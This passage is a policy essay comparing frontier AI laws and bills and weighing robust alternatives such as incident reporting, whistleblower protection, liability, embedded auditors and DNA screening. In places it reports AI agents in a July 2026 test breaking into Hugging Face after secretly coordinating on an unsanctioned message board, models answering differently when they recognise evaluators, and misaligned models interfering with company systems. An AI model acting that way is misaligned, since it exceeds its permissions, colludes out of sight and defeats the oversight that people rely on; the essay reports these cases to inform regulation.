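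The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois laws and describes all three as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their definitions are also similar. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June House draft largely matched all three in its definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer.

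The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Even the June version's distillation clause would not have covered the efficient system, which costs about $150,000 to train and need not be distilled from another model.

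Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office gives the bill's threshold as 10^26 operations, the same as California's. Larger companies would have additional duties, and the very largest would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures continuously. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee.

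Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, uses the lower figure of 10^25. The company based the draft on a June policy framework. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework would apply only to developers that also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

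Both federal texts define the harm they aim to prevent in fairly neutral terms. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of a disaster on the scale set out in New York's law. The risk would have to involve a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. None of these criteria depends on how the model works. But the provisions apply only to models above the compute threshold, so a model below it could pose the same risk without being covered.

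### Three systems and an assembled product

A product built from several models poses a different problem for these definitions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that individual models are a poor target for regulation because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware.

Suppose a company combines 20 specialised models, each trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and adds software that divides up the work and checks the results. Together they match the best single model. Each model is below every threshold discussed here, but their combined training compute is:

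20 × 8 × 10^24 = 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The table gives the most likely result for this product and the three imagined systems. New York's and Illinois's laws should generally produce the same results as California's.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient system | In, because of its capabilities | Out | Out | Out |
| Shared learner | In | In | In | In |
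| Local learner: original developer | In | In | In | In |
| Local learner: ordinary owner | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Product made of 20 models | Uncertain | Probably out | Probably out | Probably out |

Under the EU's AI Act, the efficient system's classification depends on whether it has "high-impact capabilities". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets that test. Under the American texts, the compute figure determines the classification before anyone considers what the model can do.

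The EU's advantage is smaller in practice than the table suggests. A university department may not know that its model matches the most advanced ones, and the Commission can't designate a model it doesn't know about. If thousands of developers trained such models, designating them one at a time would take far too long.

The shared learner qualifies everywhere because of its original training, but it remains unclear when its nightly changes create new duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a company deploys a model, which doesn't obviously include a change in the weights. The official in charge would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria, and could try to settle the question in them.

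With the local learner, the problem is the definition of a developer. A hospital's copy may still be a frontier model after a year of learning, but the hospital does far too little training of its own to count as a developer under California's definition or the FRONTIER Act's, or as a provider under the EU's rules. Few hospitals would meet the revenue or spending test in Anthropic's framework either.

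How the law treats the assembled product depends on the difference between a model and a system. The EU's AI Act treats models as components of systems, and its rules on systemic risk apply to models. None of the 20 models matches the frontier on its own. The Commission could perhaps argue that one of them does when it has the other 19 as tools, since the annex's criteria include the tools a model can use. That would be a bold reading, and the company would probably challenge it.

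California's wording is more favourable to regulators because it defines an AI model as a kind of "machine-based system". A prosecutor could argue that the whole product is one model and add up the compute used to train all 20 of its models. But California counts the compute used for the original training run and the developer's later changes to the model, which suggests a single model with a single training history. The prosecutor's argument is weaker still if the company bought the 20 models from different suppliers. A court could at least consider whether California's law covers this product, whereas the efficient system is clearly outside it.

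### Who can change a definition

LawAI recommends that a law include regular reviews, name a capable body to update the definition, and give that body the information and expertise to do it. The laws and bills differ widely in how much power they give such a body.

| Text | Who can bring in a model below the line | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by designating one model or lowering the threshold | No fixed time to designate a model; three to six months for objections to a new threshold |
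| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | Normally the January after a bill passes |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress | No limit |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress | No limit |

The Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, a legal change that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. Under the Act, the Commission must take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks, which would probably work better than lowering the compute figure to 10^23, since that would cover many harmless models.

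Similarly, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of California's law would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

Suppose someone revealed the efficient system in March 2027. The department might recommend a new definition by January 2028. If the legislature passed an ordinary bill later that year, it would take effect in January 2029, almost two years after the disclosure. Legislators could act without waiting for the recommendation, and a two-thirds majority could make the change effective immediately.

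Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the threshold at least every two years. The official would have to choose the level that best covers models posing catastrophic risk and leaves out others, taking account of algorithmic efficiency. But the bill only lets the official raise the threshold, so if better algorithms caused it to miss dangerous models, the official could report the problem but could not lower the threshold to cover them.

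Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill as flexible because licensed outside bodies would assess companies' safety frameworks, so Congress wouldn't have to write technical standards into law. He is right that the assessments could adapt. Applicants for a licence would have to explain how their methods would keep up with new technology, and the government could revoke a licence if those methods became obsolete. But the bill is not flexible about extending its coverage to models it has missed.

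Limiting officials in this way has a reasonable purpose. Deciding which companies must obey a law is a political choice, and an agency that can extend its own authority may do so too readily. Companies also invest based on the existing definition. A temporary power would address some of these concerns. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act expire after 45 or 90 days, and Congress could let the Under Secretary designate a single dangerous model for a similar period while legislators decide whether to change the definition.

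Anthropic's draft is more rigid about standards. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, stronger rules would have to come from Congress.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a response from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the company would revise the wording on state laws to make clear that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators. He also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the bill's risk thresholds, which came from California law.

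The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks from "frontier AI". California might argue that it can still regulate the efficient system because the system isn't frontier AI under the federal definition. The developer could reply that Congress deliberately excluded smaller training runs from the definition to leave them unregulated. The system could then remain outside both state and federal rules while a court decided.

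## Rules that do not depend on how the system is built

Some rules need no definition of a frontier model. A company that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer's sequence belongs to a dangerous virus without knowing whether an AI model helped design it. Rules like this could still work if a change in AI design made compute thresholds useless. Most of them still depend on other conditions, such as a developer being large enough for a regulator to notice.

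A policy tool is robust if it still works after the design of AI systems changes. To work, it has to find the dangerous system, or at least the danger that system creates, and give someone the power to act, both in time to prevent serious harm. For example, an investigation that identifies the developer of a bioweapon-capable model a year after an attack comes too late.

### Rules for companies

A law could base duties on features of the company instead of the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Anthropic is far above that threshold, having spent $8.9 billion on compute alone in the first half of 2026.

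They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't change after it ships, but they supervise a whole bank because bad management can make a safe product risky overnight. The bank comparison suits the shared learner, whose safety depends on what its company does every night.

A company-based rule would require a company to report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it trains, stores or runs, so nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The company would also report between those dates on any decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially. The rule could cover dangers that no test of a single model would reveal, such as a badly guarded training method or a saboteur on the staff. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a very capable agent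 that lacks knowledge about making pathogens and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own tests, but the two could be dangerous if used together.

A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. American courts and bank regulators can already treat connected companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be obvious in an industry with five to ten American firms at the frontier.

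California and New York already use revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, but only among those that have also crossed a compute threshold, so there is little direct evidence about a rule based on company size alone. The nearest precedent is bank supervision, which didn't prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

The spending test assumes that dangerous AI is expensive to develop. If the inventor of the efficient system spent a hundred times the cost of its final training run on research, the total would be about $15 million, or 1.5% of the sample limit. Lowering the limit that far would cover many start-ups that do nothing dangerous. The sample wording also refers to "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" trained on large datasets, so the developer of a brain-like system might argue that the rule does not apply to it.

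Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and that they don't have a very good answer to that problem. They still think the largest companies would need special rules, because those companies would encounter new dangers first.

### Products and agents

Goemans and colleagues call rules for companies "entity governance" and propose them as one of several layers around model testing. They warn that licensing could protect established companies from competitors and that internal safety procedures could become mere paperwork.

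Another layer, system governance, applies to products built from models. A company that turns an ordinary model into a far more capable coding agent knows more about that agent than the model's developer does, so it should take at least some responsibility for testing it. System governance would help with the product made of 20 small models, which probably falls outside the American definitions. Most products add little to what their models can do, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to find the few that matter among so many.

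Agent governance sets rules for what AI agents may do and how they interact. It might limit which files an agent can open, or give each agent an identifier so investigators can trace its actions to an owner. It could also include testing agents in groups, because agents that are safe alone may collude or interfere with each other.

Identifiers for AI agents don't depend on how the agents work. A bank could refuse any automated payment that lacked one, whether the agent ran on a transformer or something else. But a criminal's agent won't identify itself voluntarily, so identifiers offer protection only where someone else controls access to what the agent needs. They wouldn't stop an agent from explaining to its owner how to grow a virus, because it can do that without anyone else's permission.

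### Incident reports

Incident reporting rules apply when something goes wrong, so in principle they can cover any kind of system. California usually requires reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state must also accept reports from the public. The EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposed federal framework would also set a 15-day deadline.

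California officials can use these reports to respond to particular incidents, and legislators can use them to learn which dangers are real before writing stricter rules. Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, trace this "trust but verify" approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They think California still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

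An incident can warn of a worse one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. If other companies learn exactly what happened, they can check their systems for the same problem. Also in July, METR published a separate outline of the questions an outside investigation should answer and the access it might need.

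Evidence from medicine gives reason to doubt that AI developers will report every incident. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) reports that a search of 795 patients' records at three American hospitals found 393 cases of harm from treatment. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four. AI developers have similar reasons not to report incidents, and their legal duty to report helps only if they recognise an incident as serious.

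Even poor reporting could be useful for the shared learner. Suppose a new fault harms one user in a million and the system has 100 million users. About 100 people would be harmed, so even if only 1% of cases reached the company, it would expect one report. The company could then search its logs for the rest and restore an earlier version. With 10,000 separate local learners, the same fault might appear in one copy at one hospital, whose staff could easily mistake it for an ordinary software error.

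The laws in force are much less robust to changes in system design because their duties apply only to models above a compute threshold. A legislature could fix that by requiring a report from any developer that learns its system has contributed to harm above a set level. This would cost a careful small company almost nothing unless something went wrong. The rule would still miss incidents that nobody connects to AI. For example, investigators who find an engineered virus may never learn that its maker got help from a model running on a desktop computer.

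### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees often know about a danger before there is any incident to report. Whistleblower laws make it illegal for an employer to punish them for telling the authorities. California's AI law protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

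The European Union's AI Office has run a confidential reporting tool since November 2025. EU rules against retaliation have covered reports about breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

AI companies have discouraged their staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them.

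The best evidence that employees find what others miss comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), a study of 216 cases at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, 7%. In health care, where a federal law can reward people who expose fraud against the government, the employees' share was 41%. Employees may therefore report fraud more often if they are offered money as well as protection from dismissal.

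An employee who reports an AI danger may have nothing illegal to point to, because training a dangerous model, unlike fraud, often isn't a crime. California's law helps by covering reports of dangers as well as violations, though an engineer on an unrelated team who notices a danger may have to rely on older laws that protect reports of illegal conduct.

Whistleblowing also needs enough people to know what is happening. Suppose each person who knows about a danger has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 such people, the chance of at least one report is:

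1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

The chance of a report from a team of five is about 10%, before accounting for the loyalty of people who founded a company together. Security measures can create the same problem in a large company. If the company restricts a training method to 20 employees to prevent leaks, only those 20 people could warn the government about it, and the chance of a report falls to 33%. A security plan could deal with this by naming an official, cleared to hear secrets, to whom those employees can report.

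### Liability for harm

If a developer has to pay for the harm its system causes, it has a reason to prevent that harm however the system works. In the United States, an injured person can already sue a developer under general negligence law for failing to take reasonable care, though they have to prove that the failure caused the injury. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have written this duty of care into a statute for frontier developers and let the state's Attorney General seek damages. Ball and Ramakrishnan give differing views, in separate papers, on whether frontier regulation should replace this liability or use it.

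The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, will apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A company can also remain liable for defects caused by updates it controls. These last two provisions suit the shared learner, and the one on learning after sale could also help someone harmed by a local learner.

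California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The case is less than three weeks old, so we don't yet know how courts will treat such claims, but it shows that a state can sue an AI developer for harm that occurred before any release.

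Liability gives little protection against a catastrophe caused by a company with little money. Suppose releasing a system creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 billion in damage:

average harm to society: 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

average loss to a company worth $1 million: 0.001 × $1 million = $1,000

A $50,000 safeguard that removes the risk would be an excellent investment for society but a waste of money for the company, because bankruptcy limits what the company can lose. A law could require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them. But a group that gives its model away anonymously won't buy insurance, and the EU directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business.

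### Auditors inside the company

An auditor who can examine a company's internal work can assess risks before harm occurs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of whole companies, covering misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction. The auditors would examine training processes, internal uses of models and records of decisions, and would interview staff.

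The proposal sorts audits into four assurance levels by how much an outsider has to take on trust. At the lowest level, an auditor examines one system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. Fortune (2026) compares this to the external evaluations AI labs already use. At the second level, the auditor sees more internal information and assesses the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

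These audits suit a changing system because every finding comes with conditions. An auditor might conclude that the shared learner is safe as long as its learning rule stays the same and it refuses at least 99% of a set of dangerous requests. If either condition failed, the conclusion would lapse automatically. Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes, because a finding can become misleading within days.

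Testing only the finished model can miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model might interfere with a company's systems, or with the training of its successor, long before release. According to Apollo, no test of the finished model could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack.

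Anthropic is now trying to give evaluators permanent access. Its chief executive, Amodei, announced the plan on September 12, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues for slowing AI development. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That is about $200 million a year each, or twenty times the budget of the US government's testing centre.

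*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators have access at Anthropic comparable to an employee's, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio is also working with the company, and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess.

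Critics doubt that auditors who work inside a company will stay independent of it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo agrees that auditors need to talk to staff, because even a million documents can be useless. But he worries that auditors will make friends at staff drinks and find it harder to criticise the company. He also objects to Anthropic's right to redact proprietary information. Anthropic has promised not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it has already redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research.

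Payment creates another conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says money from a common pool or the government would be better. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides strong evidence for that from a two-year experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

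Testing AI is harder than measuring smoke, because a model may behave differently when it recognises its tester. Krywko describes experiments by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in which models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but the written reasoning of newer models no longer showed that they had recognised the person.

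More auditors also mean more places where secrets can leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

Most of this access is voluntary, though Illinois will require yearly audits from 2027. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

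Auditing works best for the shared learner, because one company holds every version, log and test result. Auditors could assess how the local learner's developer trained the original model, but they couldn't examine the copies held by 10,000 owners. The developer of the efficient system may never ask for an audit, and a government can't require one from a developer it hasn't heard of.

### Triggers based on capability or harm

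A law could apply to any developer whose system has a dangerous ability or has already caused serious harm. Such a law would cover the efficient system without covering thousands of harmless models trained with the same amount of compute. Anthropic's proposed federal framework starts with compute thresholds, but The Decoder reports that the company eventually wants to switch to capability thresholds because it expects dangerous models to need less compute.

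A trigger based on harm is easier to apply than one based on test scores, because a regulator can investigate an event instead of interpreting a score, but it takes effect only after the harm has happened. Legislators could partly fix this by also counting failed attempts and near misses. The full rules would then take effect if a model escaped its developer's control for an hour, even if it did no damage.

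A rule triggered by a model's capabilities can discourage the testing it depends on. If finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, a company saves money by not looking for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that dangerous properties may first arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. They would apply duties to large developers whatever their tests show, so that those companies have less reason to avoid testing. Smaller developers would still have an incentive not to test, which is one reason to let outsiders run the tests.

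The US government already uses a classified test of cyber skills to decide which models are capable enough to deserve attention. According to ARI (2026), an American policy group that favours stronger AI rules, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on criteria it hasn't specified. That would give the government real power, but developers can't prepare for a standard they can't read, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it fairly.

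Tests must also remain valid. A written exam that measures a language model's knowledge of biology might be a poor measure of what a robot could do if it had learned laboratory work by practice. An agency would therefore have to update its tests as designs changed, much as it would have to update a compute threshold. A law can make this easier by naming the harm and leaving the choice of test to the agency.

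An agency could look for open-weight models that resemble the efficient system by running cheap automated tests on every model developers publish. If 10,000 new models appeared in a year, quick tests at $100 each would cost $1 million. Full tests at $50,000 each for the 1% with the worst results would add $5 million, bringing the total to $6 million. The agency would miss models that developers kept private, and it couldn't recall a dangerous model that people had already downloaded, but it could warn hospitals and software companies.

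### Making people harder to hurt

Protecting the target doesn't require finding the AI system. Goemans and colleagues call this societal resilience and see it as a complement to their other layers, for when those fail or arrive late.

Someone who wants to build a virus from a digital design usually needs DNA. Many suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If an order matches part of a known pathogen, an expert decides whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. The US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen orders this way. A person spending their own money can buy from a supplier that doesn't, and many suppliers that do screen do so voluntarily.

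Screening has performed badly in at least one test. Researchers led by Kevin Esvelt at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Better software would help, but an attacker needs only one supplier to make a mistake. If each of 38 suppliers caught 90% of such orders, the chance that all of them caught an order sent to every one would be:

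0.9^38 ≈ 2%

The attacker would also be refused nine times on average before the first success. If suppliers had to report refused orders to the police and to each other, they would have several chances to identify the attacker before any DNA arrived.

AI can weaken DNA screening. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI design programs to rewrite 72 dangerous proteins in tens of thousands of ways. Existing screening software missed many of the new versions. After updates, it caught an average of 97% of those most likely to work. Screening therefore relies on its own technical assumption, that dangerous DNA resembles something already in a database. Machines that make DNA in a buyer's own laboratory create another gap unless they also screen the DNA they make.

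Other forms of resilience include faster repair of software flaws, reserves of protective equipment and better detection of new diseases. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier models to help with much of this. A programme at Britain's AI Security Institute studies how people use AI in practice and could reveal risks such as financial instability caused by automated agents.

Resilience works the same way against all three imagined systems, but somebody has to choose what to defend, because each defense works only against certain threats. Screening DNA, for example, does nothing against a cyberattack. An AI system might also create a danger nobody had prepared for.

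| Tool | Efficient system | Shared learner | Local learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company spending rule | Misses the developer | Covers the developer | Covers the original developer but not owners |
| Incident reports | Late, and only if someone identifies the system | Strong, because the company can search its logs | Weak, because owners may not recognise a fault |
| Whistleblower protection | Weak in a small team | Strong | Strong at the developer, weaker among owners |
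| Liability | Weak if the developer has little money | Useful when victims can prove the cause | Useful, but courts must divide responsibility |
| Embedded auditors | Little use without an invitation | Strong | Limited to the original model |
| Capability trigger | Works if someone tests the system | Works with frequent tests | Requires tests of individual copies |
| DNA screening | Works if suppliers take part | Works if suppliers take part | Works if suppliers take part |

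### Premature, toothless or too late

Goemans and colleagues want to keep model testing and add these layers to it. They accept that some of their proposals may prove infeasible, but they argue for starting anyway because institutions take time to build, and a government that waited until model testing had clearly failed would have nothing ready.

Opponents can reply that the new layers would spread scarce experts over too many tasks and leave companies with a patchwork of overlapping duties. Lawfare raises a related concern about burdens on smaller AI companies behind the frontier. Audits are the clearest example, since a company like Anthropic can host six evaluators but a start-up with ten employees would struggle to answer their questions. Reporting duties and whistleblower protection cost much less, so this objection is a reason to limit audits to large companies rather than to drop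 the whole programme.

ARI makes the opposite complaint, that the rules demand too little. It says no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks of its models, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its published plan, but a company with a poor plan can pass the audit and remain dangerous. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect a company's decisions.

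*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning that competition while preparing to go public. The record supports Karpf's doubts about relying on promises. Embedded auditors may still be useful, though, since METR has already disagreed publicly with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold.

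Steven Byrnes's objection is harder to answer. If a brain-like method that needs little compute spread as widely as he expects, auditors would still check the large companies, but the danger would no longer be confined to those companies. One reader of his essay concluded that researchers would have to solve alignment before anyone invented such a system, because governance couldn't contain it afterwards.

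### A small core with replaceable rules

A legislature could put the most robust duties in a statute and leave the technical details to an agency. The permanent part might contain four things:

- Any developer that learns its AI system has caused, or nearly caused, severe harm must report it.
- Anyone who reports such a danger to the authorities has legal protection, whatever their job title and however small their employer.
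- Developers must take reasonable care to prevent severe harm, and those that sell powerful systems must have insurance.
- Suppliers of especially dangerous materials, starting with DNA, must screen orders and report suspicious ones.

None of these rules refers to neural networks, training runs or weights. Alongside them, the agency would maintain compute thresholds, lists of tests and rules for re-testing. Each of these technical rules would expire after a year or two unless the agency renewed it. Companies above a spending limit would also have to admit independent auditors, chosen by the agency and paid from a common fund.

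This answers much of the complaint about burden, because a small developer of harmless software would rarely have to do more than take ordinary care. It also partly answers ARI, because a duty of reasonable care holds a company to a standard it didn't write. But courts would need years to establish what reasonable care means for AI, and a failure to take it may come to light only after an accident. The agency could help courts settle the standard sooner by publishing minimum precautions.

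The arrangement would have other drawbacks. The agency would need engineers who could earn far more at AI companies. Businesses would find it harder to plan, since a rule might change within two years. Insurance would raise costs for honest developers without affecting anonymous ones. Mandatory DNA screening would delay some legitimate research and require suppliers to keep information about their customers. An agency that could extend its own technical rules might also overreach, so a legislature would probably want the power to cancel them.

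If someone suddenly developed a cheap and powerful system, these core rules would mostly provide earlier warning and some defence. An employee might report the discovery, or an agency's tests might find the system soon after its developer published it. If both failed, DNA screening and repaired software would still make some kinds of mass harm harder to cause, but only if governments had paid for them beforehand, because copies might spread within a few weeks, too quickly for anyone to set up a national screening system.
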